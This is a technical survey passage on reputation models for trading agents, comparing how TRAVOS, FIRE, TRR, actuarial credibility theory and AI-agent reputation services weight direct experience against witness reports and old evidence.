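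TRAVOS, which Teacy and colleagues introduced in 2005, sets a threshold on confidence instead of the number of dealings. The buyer first estimates the seller's success rate from its own record alone. It then uses the Beta distribution to calculate the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen distance of that estimate. If the probability reaches a required minimum, the buyer does not consult anyone. Otherwise it asks witnesses, discounts the reports it has reason to doubt, and adds the resulting counts to its own.

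With a distance of 0.2 and a minimum confidence of 95%, the buyer with three good dealings in three has an estimate of 0.80 and a confidence of 87%, so it asks other agents. After eight good dealings in eight, its confidence is 96% and it stops asking. A record divided evenly between good and bad would need 22 dealings to reach the minimum. The Chernoff bound requires 47 dealings in both cases because it does not depend on the outcomes.

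This rule can change the score abruptly. Suppose the witnesses' reports, after discounting, count as 53 dealings, of which 80% were good. After seven good dealings of its own, the buyer's record makes up about 12% of the evidence, and R is 0.81. The eighth good dealing raises the buyer's confidence above the minimum, so the buyer drops the reports, α jumps to 1, and R rises to 0.90. If the ninth dealing goes badly, confidence falls to 94%, the buyer uses the reports again, and R falls to 0.80.

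A jump of that size after one ordinary delivery is hard to defend, and a gradual weight would avoid it. TRAVOS does have the advantage of consulting witnesses again after a bad surprise. A rule that only counts dealings never does this, because its α can never fall. With these settings, TRAVOS also starts saving messages much sooner than the linear schedule does.

Zhang and Cohen object that TRAVOS rates witnesses solely by the buyer's own experience of their advice, which leaves a new buyer with little evidence. They compared how accurately buyers could identify dishonest witnesses under each model, with TRAVOS's settings tuned for the best result. Their own model did better at every share of dishonest buyers from 20% to 80%, and its lead was larger for buyers with less experience. The comparison tested the weights on witnesses, so it did not show which model evaluates sellers better.

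### Counting the evidence on both sides

Among the models covered so far, the amount of evidence held by witnesses affects the buyer's weight only in TRAVOS, and only after the buyer has decided to ask them. *FIRE*, a 2004 model by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, includes it in the formula from the start. Each source of information has a fixed coefficient that expresses how much the designer values it, and a reliability that depends on the evidence currently available. A source's weight is the product of the two, divided by the sum of these products for all sources.

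The coefficient in their experiments was 2.0 for the buyer's own ratings and 1.0 for witness reports. If r_I is the reliability of the buyer's record and r_S that of the reports, and the buyer has no other sources, then

α = 2r_I/(2r_I + r_S)

Each reliability starts as n/m, where n is the number of ratings and m is the number at which the ratio reaches 1. FIRE then multiplies this ratio by a consistency factor similar to REGRET's but half as severe, so a seller that succeeds half the time gets a factor of 0.5 instead of 0.

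Suppose m is 10, ignoring consistency. A buyer with three dealings has an r_I of 0.3. If its witnesses have supplied ten or more ratings, r_S is 1 and α is 0.38. If they have supplied only two, r_S is 0.2 and α is 0.75. The buyer's own record is the same in both cases, but it gets twice the weight when there are few witness ratings. Schedules that depend on n alone cannot make this adjustment.

The weighting also differs beyond the threshold. When both sources are fully reliable, α is 2/3, and it stays there even after a thousand dealings, so an experienced buyer would still notice if all its witnesses began to complain. But under the cap, ten ratings from witnesses count as much as ten thousand, and the 2:1 ratio between the coefficients reflects the designers' opinion that direct experience is more reliable.

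FIRE has two further sources, which are rules written by the agent's owner, such as "government sellers keep their promises", and references that the seller collects from past customers and presents itself. The rules had a coefficient of 4.0 and the references 0.5. If all four sources had full reliability, the buyer's own record would have a weight of only 27%, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it is the best evidence. The weights apply only to sellers, because this version of the model assumes that witnesses tell the truth.

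The test market contained 100 service providers, of which 10 were good, 55 ordinary, 10 bad and 25 erratic. Each trust model guided 500 consumers. Service quality fell as the distance between provider and consumer grew, so two honest consumers could have different experiences of the same provider. FIRE's users gained about 40% more than users of SPORAS, a centralised system that treats all ratings alike. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to FIRE separating a consumer's own experience from other consumers' experience, which is plausible in a market designed so that location affects quality.

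They also compared consumers who used only their own ratings with consumers who also used witness reports. Those with reports did better for about the first 40 interactions, after which the two groups performed equally. This is some of the most direct evidence that the value of reports fades with experience. But the 40 interactions are a consumer's total across all providers, so a designer cannot infer from them how many dealings with one counterparty are enough. The list of experimental settings also omits the value of m.

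The references from sellers showed a similar pattern. They helped most in the first interaction, and agents that used them stayed ahead for the first 44 interactions. After that, these agents occasionally fell slightly behind, because sellers present only their best ratings. Huynh and colleagues concluded that the coefficient for references should change over an agent's life, and a later version of FIRE adapts its coefficients.

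### When the buyer is a poor judge

A larger n makes the buyer's record more accurate only if the buyer can tell a good outcome from a bad one. Rosaci, Sarné and Garruzzo, in *TRR*, a 2011 model whose name stands for Trust-Reliability-Reputation, add the buyer's expertise, e, to the weight:

α = e × n/N while n is below N, and α = e from then on

Each buyer has a separate expertise value, from 0 to 1, for each kind of service. The system administrator sets N. If N is 20, a buyer with an expertise of 0.4 has an α of 0.2 after ten dealings and can reach at most 0.4, while a buyer with an expertise of 0.9 has an α of 0.45 after ten dealings and can reach 0.9.

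The ceiling makes sense because repetition removes chance errors but not errors of judgement. A buyer that cannot read code will not learn from its hundredth security audit whether the auditor missed something. Such a buyer is justified in always giving witnesses some weight, provided that they are better judges. The weakness is that the agent supplies its own value of e. An agent that overrates its expertise gives its own record too much weight, and the formula does not correct for this.

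The weight applies to both sellers and witnesses, since every agent in TRR gives and receives trust scores. A seller's shared reputation is the average of the other agents' trust in it, weighted by the buyer's trust in each of them. In an example from Rosaci and colleagues, three witnesses rate a seller at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, and the buyer trusts them at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The result is 0.55/1.4, or 0.39, because the one witness the buyer trusts highly gave the seller a low rating.

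Witnesses send their own blended scores, so the same first-hand evidence can enter a score more than once, as in Gaur and Sharma's model. TRR solves for all the scores at once instead of calculating new scores from old ones. With 100 agents and one kind of service, there are 9,900 unknowns. The paper calls the equations linear, although they multiply unknown trust values together.

The test used the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, a simulated competition in which art appraisers buy opinions on paintings from one another and accurate appraisers win more clients. One agent used TRR, and another used RRAF, an earlier model by two of the same designers, with the individual weight fixed at 0.71. The other 98 were standard competitors, and the share giving unreliable opinions varied from 10% to 90%. Rosaci and colleagues report a significant advantage for TRR. The fixed-weight agent earned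 most when half the competitors were unreliable, the condition for which 0.71 had proved best, and less at other proportions. The TRR agent's earnings did not depend on the proportion.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a moving weight, because TRR also changed how agents calculate reputation. Rosaci and colleagues attribute the improvement to that second change, which links all the trust scores. To isolate the effect of the weight, they would have needed a third agent that combined TRR's reputation formula with a fixed α. They also describe one game for each proportion of unreliable agents, with a single agent on each side.

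### The community average as a threshold

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Robust Model for Trust Evaluation during Interactions between Agents*, set N for each kind of task to the average number of interactions that members of the community have had on it. Once an agent reaches N, α is 1.

The model has three modules. Direct trust comes from the agent's own dealings with the counterparty, indirect trust from chains of trusted neighbours who know the counterparty, and reputation from everyone who has dealt with the counterparty on any task. Direct trust has weight α. The remaining 1 − α goes first to indirect trust, in proportion to the number of chains found, and whatever is left goes to reputation. The same threshold, N, applies to the number of chains and the number of dealings, even though ten chains and ten dealings are hardly comparable amounts of evidence. If the counterparty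 is a complete newcomer, the agent uses the average reputation of all members.

An average adapts to markets where trade is rare or frequent, and nobody has to choose it. But it measures how much other agents trade, which is not necessarily related to how much evidence a judgement needs. If members average two interactions, an agent would stop listening to others after two. By the Chernoff bound, two interactions guarantee at 95% confidence only that the estimate is within 0.96 of the truth, which is almost no guarantee. If trade in the community doubled, an agent's existing record would lose half its weight, even though the record had not changed. The definition is also ambiguous, since it could mean the average for each pair of agents or for each agent across all its partners. In a market where every agent makes a hundred purchases from fifty sellers, the first reading gives an N of 2 and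 the second an N of 100.

The weight on direct experience, α, can drop suddenly after an agent's first dealing with a counterparty on a given task. Before that dealing, the agent can use its experience with the counterparty on other tasks, at half weight. If N is 10 and the agent has had ten dealings on other tasks, α is 0.5. After the first dealing on the task itself, the agent counts only that dealing, and α falls to 0.1. The lower weight suits a record of one, but the agent has discarded ten dealings that it previously treated as useful. Liang and colleagues present the design without experiments, so there is no evidence on how much these features matter in practice.

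Kiefhaber reports what happens when a designer chooses such settings badly. Computers in a network must decide which other machines to rely on, and some machines change their behaviour several times during a run. Each machine calculates its confidence in its own record from the number, age and consistency of its experiences. It uses only the reports of others when its confidence is below a lower threshold, only its own record when its confidence is above an upper threshold, and a mixture in between.

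An automated search looked for the settings that gave the highest and lowest total benefit over 8,000 interactions, each worth between 0 and 1. Direct experience alone scored 5,724. Adding the confidence measure without reports scored 6,136 with the best settings and 5,162 with the worst. With reports, the scores ranged from 5,912 to 6,145. The reports therefore raised the best score by only 9 points but the worst by 750. Most designers in this section have no principled way to set a threshold, so they have a strong reason to keep witnesses in the calculation.

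### Whether earlier models kept the weight fixed

Gaur and colleagues presented their rising weight in 2010 and wrongly described existing systems in general as keeping the weight fixed. Six years earlier, Ramchurn and colleagues had published a rule in a journal that, once max is corrected to min, is α = n/N up to a maximum of 1. With N at 100, this is exactly the linear schedule.

Several similar models appeared within a few years. Sabater's monograph on REGRET dates from 2003, FIRE from 2004 and TRAVOS from 2005, and Zhang and Cohen presented the first version of their model in 2006. Even the Beta Reputation System of 2002 gives the buyer's own dealings a growing share of the evidence as they accumulate. If witnesses report a hundred dealings and the buyer has had fifty, the buyer's own make up a third of the evidence.

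The claim has some basis. Yu found that many models use a fixed weight, and the first REGRET paper allows its weights to change over time but keeps them constant in its experiments. A year after Gaur and colleagues, Rosaci and colleagues made much the same complaint, which was true of their own earlier model, RRAF. They also list FIRE among the models that leave the weighting to the user. This is half right, because the user fixes the coefficients but the resulting weights change with the evidence. Gaur and colleagues could fairly have said that many systems fixed the weight. Their schedule's addition to the 2004 rule was a specific number, 0.01.

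## The weight that statistics would choose

Most of the schedules so far set the weight from the buyer's record alone, but the right weight also depends on how accurate the reports are.

Let p be the seller's true success rate with this buyer. The blend R = αI + (1 − α)S estimates p, and a reasonable aim is to choose the α that minimizes R's mean squared error. Two quantities determine that α. The first is σ², the variance of a single dealing's outcome. The average of n independent dealings has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The second is m, the mean squared error of the shared reputation S as an estimate of p, which includes any consistent bias among the witnesses as well as their chance errors.

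If the errors in I and S are independent, and I is right on average, the expected squared error of R is

α²σ²/n + (1 − α)²m

Raising α increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

ασ²/n = (1 − α)m

and therefore

α = m/(m + σ²/n) = n/(n + k), where k = σ²/m

The *shrinkage constant*, k, is the number of dealings at which the buyer's own record and the shared reputation should get equal weight. It has this name because the formula pulls, or shrinks, a short record towards S.

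At this weight, the blend has a smaller expected error than either source alone. Mahler (1986), in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters*, points out that the reciprocals of the two sources' squared errors add up to the reciprocal of the blend's squared error. When the two sources are equally accurate, the blend therefore has half the squared error of either one.

### How fast the weight should rise

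For a seller who succeeds 80% of the time, the variance of one dealing is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If the witnesses are typically wrong by 0.1, m is 0.01 and k is 16. The table compares the resulting weights with those for better and worse witnesses, and with Gaur and Sharma's linear schedule.

| Typical error of witnesses | k | α after 5 dealings | After 16 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
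| 0.05 | 64 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Linear schedule, step 0.01 | – | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Halving the witnesses' typical error quadruples k. The buyer needs 64 dealings before its own record deserves as much weight as the witnesses' reports if the witnesses are very good, but only two if they are poor. Gaur and Sharma were right that the good should affect how quickly the buyer comes to rely on its own record, but the witnesses' accuracy should affect it just as much.

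The kind of good affects the weight through σ². Suppose the buyer grades each delivery from 0 to 1, and the witnesses are again typically wrong by 0.1. If one maker's cables vary by about 0.05 between deliveries, k is 0.25, and the buyer's record has a weight of 0.8 after a single purchase. If a dealer's used machines vary by about 0.3, k is 9, and the record has a weight of 0.1 after the first purchase.

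The linear schedule matches n/(n + k) only if k equals 100 − n, so k must fall from 95 after five purchases to 50 after fifty and 10 after ninety. For the 80% seller, this means assuming that the witnesses' typical error is 0.04 after five purchases, 0.06 after fifty and 0.13 after ninety, and that their reports are worthless after a hundred. But a buyer's purchases do not make its witnesses less accurate, so no fixed σ² and m can justify a linear schedule.

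The optimal weight instead rises fastest at the start, when each dealing adds most to what the buyer knows, and it never reaches 1. A buyer who cared only about accuracy would therefore never stop asking witnesses, but at an α of 0.98 the benefit could easily be too small to justify asking.

The buyer from the opening example had three good dealings and one bad, while its witnesses rated the seller 0.79. I in the formula should be the raw proportion, 3/4, because the Beta estimate of 4/6 is already pulled towards 0.5. If k is 16, α is 0.2 and R is 0.78, so a buyer with a threshold of 0.75 would return to the seller.

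### Reports as dealings the buyer has not had

The Beta model leads to the same formula if the buyer treats the reports as evidence it held before its first dealing. Suppose the reports amount to *a* good outcomes and *b* bad ones. After x successes in n dealings of its own, the buyer's estimate is (a + x)/(a + b + n), which is the same as

[n/(n + a + b)] × x/n + [(a + b)/(n + a + b)] × a/(a + b)

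The first bracket is α, so k is a + b, and the shared reputation is a/(a + b). This means k is the number of dealings that the reports are worth. The twenty witnesses reported 80 good outcomes in 100, and adding one imaginary outcome of each kind makes k equal to 102.

That k is much larger than the 16 in the worked example because Jøsang and Ismail pool evidence by adding counts, which treats a dealing reported by a witness as just as informative as one of the buyer's own. Chance is then the only source of error in S. For a hundred dealings with the 80% seller, m would be 0.0016, which means a typical error of 0.04.

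If the witnesses also share a bias of 0.1, perhaps because they want something different from the goods, the bias adds 0.01 to m, and k falls from about 100 to 14. Even if the witnesses reported ten thousand dealings instead of a hundred, k would be only 16. More reports reduce chance errors but not a shared bias, so the bias limits k however many witnesses there are.

Discounting the reports lowers k. With the discount that Jøsang and Ismail propose, the twenty witnesses' hundred dealings counted as 53, so the buyer's record catches up in about half the time. Under the same formula, a report from a witness that has given good advice r times and bad advice s times counts for at most 2r/(s + 2) dealings, however many it contains. If the witness has given good advice eight times and no bad advice, the limit is 8. A report of 50 dealings from this witness counts as 6.7, and a report of 10,000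 counts as 8.0, so the witness gains very little by exaggerating its experience.

Unequal discounts change S as well as k. Wang and Singh's *Evidence-Based Trust* gives an example in which an agent, Jon, hears from two witnesses about a service provider. Alice reports eight good dealings and two bad, and Bob reports one good and four bad. Jon trusts Alice at 0.2 and Bob at 0.9. Wang and Singh use their own measure of certainty to convert trust into evidence, so after discounting, Alice's ten dealings count as 0.5 and Bob's five as 3.9. The pooled success rate falls from 60% to 27%, and k falls from 15 to 4.4. Jon's own record would therefore deserve as much weight as the witnesses' pooled reports after four or five dealings.

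The design in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* treats witnesses' reports as "weak pseudo-counts", which amounts to choosing a small k. But many small counts can add up to a large k. If each reported dealing counts as a tenth of a direct one, a thousand of them make k equal to 100. Discounting also doesn't remove a bias that the witnesses share. If they all overrate the seller by 0.1, discounting their reports equally leaves S 0.1 too high, although the buyer moves away from it sooner.

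### The same problem in insurance

Insurers faced this question long before trust models existed. In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney asked how an insurer should set an employer's premium for workplace accidents. A machine shop belongs to a class with a known average accident rate, but it also has its own accident record. If every machine shop were equally dangerous, any difference between a shop's record and the average would be due to chance, and the average would be the better guide. The more the shops' true risks differ, the more weight each shop's own record should get.

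Whitney's weight for the shop's own record, when the class average is well established, is n/(n + k), where n is the number of workers exposed and

k = P(1 − P)/ε²

Here P is the accident rate of the class and ε² is the variance of the true rates within it. The ratio is again σ²/m, with the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome as the numerator and the average squared error from applying the class rate to one shop as the denominator.

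Whitney assumed that true accident rates follow a bell curve and made several approximations. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), Bühlmann showed that neither was necessary. He derived the weight n/(n + k) without assuming any particular distribution, by finding the straight-line function of a client's average that came closest, in squared error, to the best possible estimate. The formula therefore applies to delivery times and graded quality as well as to successes and failures. In the Beta model, the best possible estimate is itself a straight line, so the two estimates agree exactly, as OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* explains.

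The parallel is imperfect because an insurer's class average describes other clients, whereas a buyer's witnesses have dealt with the seller in question, so their reports should usually be more informative than an average. The parallel is closest when nobody has dealt with the seller. The buyer can then use the average for similar sellers as S and the variance among those sellers as m. If they typically differ from the average by 0.15, k for the 80% seller is about 7. Whitney also observed that life insurers hardly face the problem, because a client dies only once and so has no record to weigh. A buyer that purchases once from each seller is in much the same position, so its choice of schedule makes little difference.

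Actuaries use a threshold rule too. Under "classical" credibility, a client's record gets full weight once it contains F claims, a number chosen to keep chance fluctuations within a stated limit. Before that point the weight is √(n/F), instead of the n/F used in trust models with thresholds. Mahler found that setting F to about eight times k keeps the classical weight within 17 percentage points of the optimal one. If k is 16, F is 128. After 16 dealings the optimal weight is then 0.50, while the square-root rule gives 0.35 and a straight line to the same threshold gives 0.13. Designers who want a threshold could therefore get much closer to the optimal weight by replacing the straight line with the square root.

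### Where the assumptions fail

The errors in I and S may not be independent. A faulty batch may reach the buyer and its witnesses in the same week, or a witness may repeat an opinion it first heard from the buyer. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the witnesses are again typically wrong by 0.1. The best weight on direct experience after five dealings falls from 0.24 to 0.04. After 100 dealings it is slightly above 1, which in practice means ignoring the reports. The weight is still 0.50 at 16 dealings, but the shift from reports to experience is more abrupt because the less accurate source now adds little to the other. Jøsang and Ismail set a related condition, that the same reputation must not be counted more than once. Gaur and Sharma's formula breaks it by adding the same witnesses' opinions after every purchase.

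Some errors in a buyer's own experience do not shrink as dealings accumulate. If the buyer misjudges every delivery by 0.1 in the same direction, the best weight on its own experience can never exceed m/(m + 0.01), where m is the witnesses' mean squared error. That limit is 0.5 when the witnesses are also typically wrong by 0.1. This gives some statistical support to the ceiling that Rosaci and colleagues place on α for buyers with little expertise. A buyer that abandons sellers after a few unlucky dealings will also underestimate them on average, because it never collects the good results that would have corrected its estimates.

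The buyer doesn't know σ² or m exactly. It can't reliably calculate σ² from its own record when that record is short. If the buyer has had three dealings and all went well, the variance is zero, which would make k zero and lead the buyer to ignore its witnesses completely. Using a typical value for the market is safer, and σ² can't exceed 0.25 when outcomes are simply good or bad. Estimating m is harder because the buyer has to compare past reports with what it later found for itself.

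A rough value of k is often good enough. Mahler shows that if k is wrong by a factor of two, α is off by at most 17 percentage points and the expected squared error rises by at most an eighth. But k depends on the square of the witnesses' typical error, so a buyer that misjudges that error by a factor of two gets k wrong by a factor of four. By Mahler's formulas, α could then be off by 33 points.

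**Stable behaviour.** Bühlmann remarked that nearly all actuarial work until then had allowed risk to differ between clients but assumed that each client's own risk stayed constant. The formula n/(n + k) makes the same assumption, since it counts a dealing from three years ago as much as yesterday's. If the seller may have changed, σ²/n understates the error of a long record, and α approaches 1 even though some of the evidence is out of date. Replacing n with a count that gives older dealings less weight would help, though old reports can mislead the buyer in the same way. This seems the least safe of the four assumptions in a market where sellers choose how to behave.

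### When the evidence conflicts

The number of dealings can also be a misleading measure of how much a record reveals. By Wang and Singh's measure, four dealings with the same outcome give a certainty of 0.54, a three-to-one split gives 0.35, and an even split gives 0.29. An earlier measure by Jøsang gives 0.80 in all three cases because it depends only on the number of dealings.

Certainty can even fall as the record grows. Wang and Singh consider ten bad dealings followed by ten good ones. Their formula gives a certainty of 0.72 after the first ten and 0.56 after all twenty.

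The optimal weight partly accounts for this through σ², which for good-or-bad outcomes is largest when the two are equally common. If witnesses are typically wrong by 0.1, k is about 5 for a seller who succeeds 95% of the time, 16 at 80% and 25 at 50%. After 20 dealings, the buyer's own record should get a weight of 0.81, 0.56 or 0.44 respectively. A mixed record gets less weight, but that weight keeps rising with more dealings, reaching 0.80 for the 50% seller after a hundred. Statistics therefore supports a much milder penalty for conflict than REGRET's later formula, which would leave the reliability of the 50% seller's record at 0 forever.

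Neither certainty nor the optimal weight depends on the order of events. Ten bad dealings followed by ten good ones suggest a seller that has improved, while twenty alternating results suggest an erratic one, but the counts are the same in both cases. Wang and Singh assume that agents have more or less fixed types, like an airline that treats all its coach passengers alike, and leave a rigorous treatment of change to future work.

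They also tested their measure on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, using each seller's past ratings to predict the next one. The measure's average error was about 10% to 20% lower than that of the running average Amazon displayed. As they acknowledge, ratings in such marketplaces are mostly positive, so this is weak evidence about how well the measure handles conflict.

A sharp conflict between the buyer's experience and its witnesses' reports is evidence that k is too high. Suppose the witnesses put a seller at 0.80, but only two of the buyer's own twelve dealings went well. With k at 16, α is 0.43 and R is 0.53, which is far from both estimates. If the assumptions behind k were right, the two sources would typically differ by about 0.15, but here they differ by 0.63. The more likely explanation is that the reports are false, out of date or about a different kind of purchase. The buyer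 should then increase m, which lowers k and moves R towards its own experience. A schedule that sets the weight from n alone cannot make this adjustment.

### Shrinkage in a reputation service for AI agents

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use the same formula in Cairn, a shared service in which AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. An agent checks a score before using something and submits a rating between 0 and 1 afterwards. Cairn combines all the ratings into a Beta estimate, μ, and then calculates

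c = n/(n + k)

score = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

with k set to 3. The count n is a discounted one, in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. Cairn does not blend in the private record of the agent that asks. The community's ratings take the place of I, and the neutral value 0.5 takes the place of S. An agent that wanted to use its own dealings as well could treat Cairn's score as its shared reputation and apply a second weight of the same form.

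Cairn reports c alongside the score, so an agent can tell an unrated tool (a score of 0.5 and a c of 0) from one that many users found mediocre. A single bad rating lowers the score only slightly. If the first rating of a new tool is the worst possible, μ falls to 1/3, but c is 1/4, so the score falls from 0.5 to 0.458.

Cairn shrinks the ratings twice, because μ already contains one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The raw average of the ratings therefore gets half the weight only after six full ratings, even though k is 3. In a field study of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a language model rated three comments by each agent, and each review counted as half a rating. The average review was above 0.65 for 73% of the agents, but three half-weight reviews can move Cairn's score at most 0.07 from 0.5, so a user with a threshold of 0.75 would have rejected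 all 5,000. Such caution is reasonable after so few reviews, but a threshold chosen for raw averages does not suit shrunken scores.

Chard and colleagues also tested the scoring in a simulation, with k at 5 and results averaged over 100 random runs. Agents chose a peer, used it and rated it. Some agents gave correct answers only part of the time but rated others honestly, and their scores ended within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average. Cairn also detected 95% of the agents that answered correctly at first and then began giving wrong answers within the simulated period. As the evidence against these agents decayed, others gradually started using them again, and Cairn flagged them a second time.

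Coordinated dishonesty was much harder to handle. "Slanderers" rated every peer 0, while "colluders" gave top ratings to their own group and 0 to everyone else. Cairn almost never flagged honest agents by mistake while slanderers were a minority, but it flagged nearly all honest agents as the number of slanderers approached that of honest raters. Its detection of colluders also collapsed once they were no longer a minority. Shrinkage limits the effect of a few false ratings, but c rises with every rating, true or false. Coordinated ratings all err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel, and Cairn can report a false score with high confidence.

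Cairn's ability to identify agents that always answered wrongly also depended on how agents chose their peers. Chard and colleagues measured this ability with the F1 score, which is 1 when Cairn finds every such agent and flags no others. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they favoured peers with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents used only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and a c of at least 0.2, because they stopped using low-rated peers and so stopped producing evidence about them. F1 does not measure how many wrong answers the agents received, so a strict filter might still protect them well. But the filter would leave an honest agent with a few unlucky early ratings little chance to recover.

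## What should count as experience

Every schedule needs a count of past dealings, and a raw count treats all dealings alike. Suppose three buyers have each had 100 satisfactory dealings with a counterparty. The first bought boxes of pens and now wants an engine. The second made its last purchase two years ago. The third hired an agent for translations and now wants it to write code. With a shrinkage constant k of 16, n/(n + k) gives all three an α of 0.86, and the linear schedule with a step of 0.01 gives them an α of 1, even though none of them has 100 dealings' worth of evidence about its next purchase.

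### Cheap purchases before an expensive one

In Gaur and Sharma's model, the price of a purchase affects how far it moves the score, but α, the weight on direct experience, rises by 0.01 whether the goods cost 10 or 10,000. A buyer that has bought enough pens would therefore ignore witnesses' reports when it orders an engine.

If sellers fail by accident, a hundred punctual deliveries of pens are some evidence of the care a seller takes with any order. They are very weak evidence if sellers fail by choice, because a seller has too little to gain from cheating on a box of pens.

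A cautious buyer could count each past dealing as its price divided by the price of the new purchase, up to a maximum of 1. A hundred boxes of pens bought at 100 each then count as one dealing when the next purchase costs 10,000, and α is 0.06. They still count as 100 dealings when the next purchase is another box of pens. The buyer has to adjust the witnesses' reports in the same way, because if the witnesses also bought only pens, their records are as irrelevant to the larger purchase as the buyer's own, and shifting weight from I to S doesn't help.

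Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting exposure instead, by capping transaction value and requiring oversight for agents that have earned little trust. If the cap were twice the largest purchase that had gone well, a buyer whose largest was 100 would need six more successful purchases before it could spend 10,000. A seller could still cheat on the 10,000 order, but only after delivering honestly on one for 6,400.

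### Old dealings

ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) call the Beta model static, because it gives each counterparty one success rate that never changes. To allow for change, the buyer can let each older dealing keep a fraction q of the weight of the next one. The latest dealing counts as 1, the one before it as q, the one before that as q², and so on. The discounted count is the sum

D = 1 + q + q² + … + q^(n−1) = (1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

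As n grows, q^n shrinks towards zero, so D can never exceed 1/(1 − q). If q is 0.95, that limit is 20, and with k at 16, α cannot exceed 20/36, or about 0.56. It reaches 0.54 after 50 dealings, and the next 50 add only about 0.02.

The right q depends on how fast the seller changes. Suppose its success rate drifts at random, by a small typical amount with each dealing. The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity, then converges to this kind of discounting. The squared error of the estimate is σ²/D, so D can replace n in the schedule. The last column of the table shows how much a seller with a success rate near 80% would have to change per dealing to justify each discount.

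| Weight kept by each older dealing | Limit of the count | Limit of α (k = 16) | Typical change per dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 98% | 50 | 0.76 | 0.008 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.86 | 0.004 |
| 100% | none | 1 | 0 |

α, the weight on direct experience, should approach 1 only if the counterparty does not change or the witnesses know nothing useful. Even a drift of 0.004 per dealing, which would take hundreds of dealings to become obvious, keeps α below 0.87.

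These limits assume that the witnesses' reports are current. In *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation*, Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths (2008) have each witness state how many dealings its report covers and when the median one took place. The text makes clear that they want the buyer to give more weight to reports that are recent and based on more dealings, but their printed formula does the reverse. At cycle 1,000 of a simulation, a witness whose median dealing was at cycle 900 gets 0.1 for recency, while one whose median was at cycle 100 gets 0.9. The experience term is also inverted, so a witness with one dealing outranks a witness with twenty.

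Discounting by position in the record doesn't help the buyer who has been away for two years, because its latest purchase still counts as 1, so that buyer needs to discount by time. If a dealing loses half its weight every year, 100 dealings from two years ago count as 25 and α is 0.61. With a half-life of six months, they count as about 6 and α is 0.28. With the three-day half-life that Chard and colleagues use in Cairn, they would have almost no weight.

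Under this kind of decay, large records do not last much longer than small ones. *Sustainability of Stack Exchange Q&A communities* (2022) models the reputations of users on question-and-answer sites with a decay factor of 0.96. In that model, a reputation based on 5 interactions fades below the baseline in about a month. A reputation based on 500 interactions starts a hundred times larger but takes only about five months.

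### Keeping the score while the evidence fades

As a record ages, the buyer could move the score towards a neutral value, reduce the evidence behind it, or do both. Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths gradually return trust towards its initial value. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) keeps the score and reduces the evidence.

Johnson's protocol lets AI agents decide together what to accept into a shared knowledge base. Each agent's score is the usual Beta estimate, a/(a + b), where a counts good outcomes, b counts bad ones, and both start at 1. Both shrink by about 1% for each round the agent is inactive. An agent with 72 good outcomes and 8 bad ones scores 0.89. After 100 idle rounds it still scores 0.89, but its total evidence, a + b, has fallen from 82 to 30.

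This works well in a blend. The buyer's estimate of an absent seller stays the same, but the smaller count lowers α, which moves R towards the witnesses' more recent view. If the buyer also moved I towards 0.5, it would discount the same record twice.

Johnson's own use of the score is less convincing. An agent's voting weight is

w = γr + (1 − γ)t

where r is the score from the agent's own track record, t is a global trust value that spreads through the network of agents, and γ is a fixed balance between them. The decay is supposed to make continued participation necessary for high influence. But it leaves r unchanged, and the amount of evidence does not appear in the formula, so an agent can return after a long absence with the local part of its vote intact. After 460 idle rounds, the agent in the example would still score 0.89 on less total evidence than a newcomer has from its two starting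 values.

The balance γ resembles α, except that designers set it by hand and it does not change with experience. Johnson's list of simulation parameters includes no value for it. Global trust and r are also on different scales. The global trust values of all agents sum to 1, so the average among 100 agents is 0.01, while r is often above 0.5. Unless an implementation rescales them, global trust will hardly affect the vote at most settings of γ.

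Johnson simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds. Under moderate adversity, 82.6% of the items that the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under simple majority voting. With more hostile agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Removing the reputation weights lowered the protocol's figures by 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points, and letting agents see each other's votes lowered them by more than 8 points in both cases. These results support weighting votes by reputation, but they do not help a designer choose a decay rate. Johnson used 0.01 throughout and leaves other rates to future work. Some of the simulated agents built up trust and then exploited it, behaviour that decay should help to catch, but the results do not show how those agents fared.

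### A seller that turns bad after 100 good dealings

Suppose a seller delivers well 100 times and then cheats on every order. The buyer stops buying when R falls below 0.75. The table shows how many bad purchases the buyer makes before stopping, when I is the proportion of good dealings and the discount, if any, is 95%. In one column, the witnesses still rate the seller at 0.95, perhaps because it cheats only this buyer. In the other, they already rate it at 0.20 because it cheated them first.

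| Rule | Witnesses at 0.95 | Witnesses at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| All dealings count equally, α = 1 | 34 | 34 |
| All dealings count equally, α = n/(n + 16) | 38 | 22 |
| Older dealings discounted, α = 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Older dealings discounted, α capped at 0.56 | 11 | 0 |

Discounting makes the biggest difference, cutting bad purchases from 34 to 6 when α is 1. The cap on α helps when witnesses have news that the buyer lacks, because the buyer can then leave before losing anything. But the cap leads to five extra bad purchases when the witnesses are wrong about how the seller treats this buyer.

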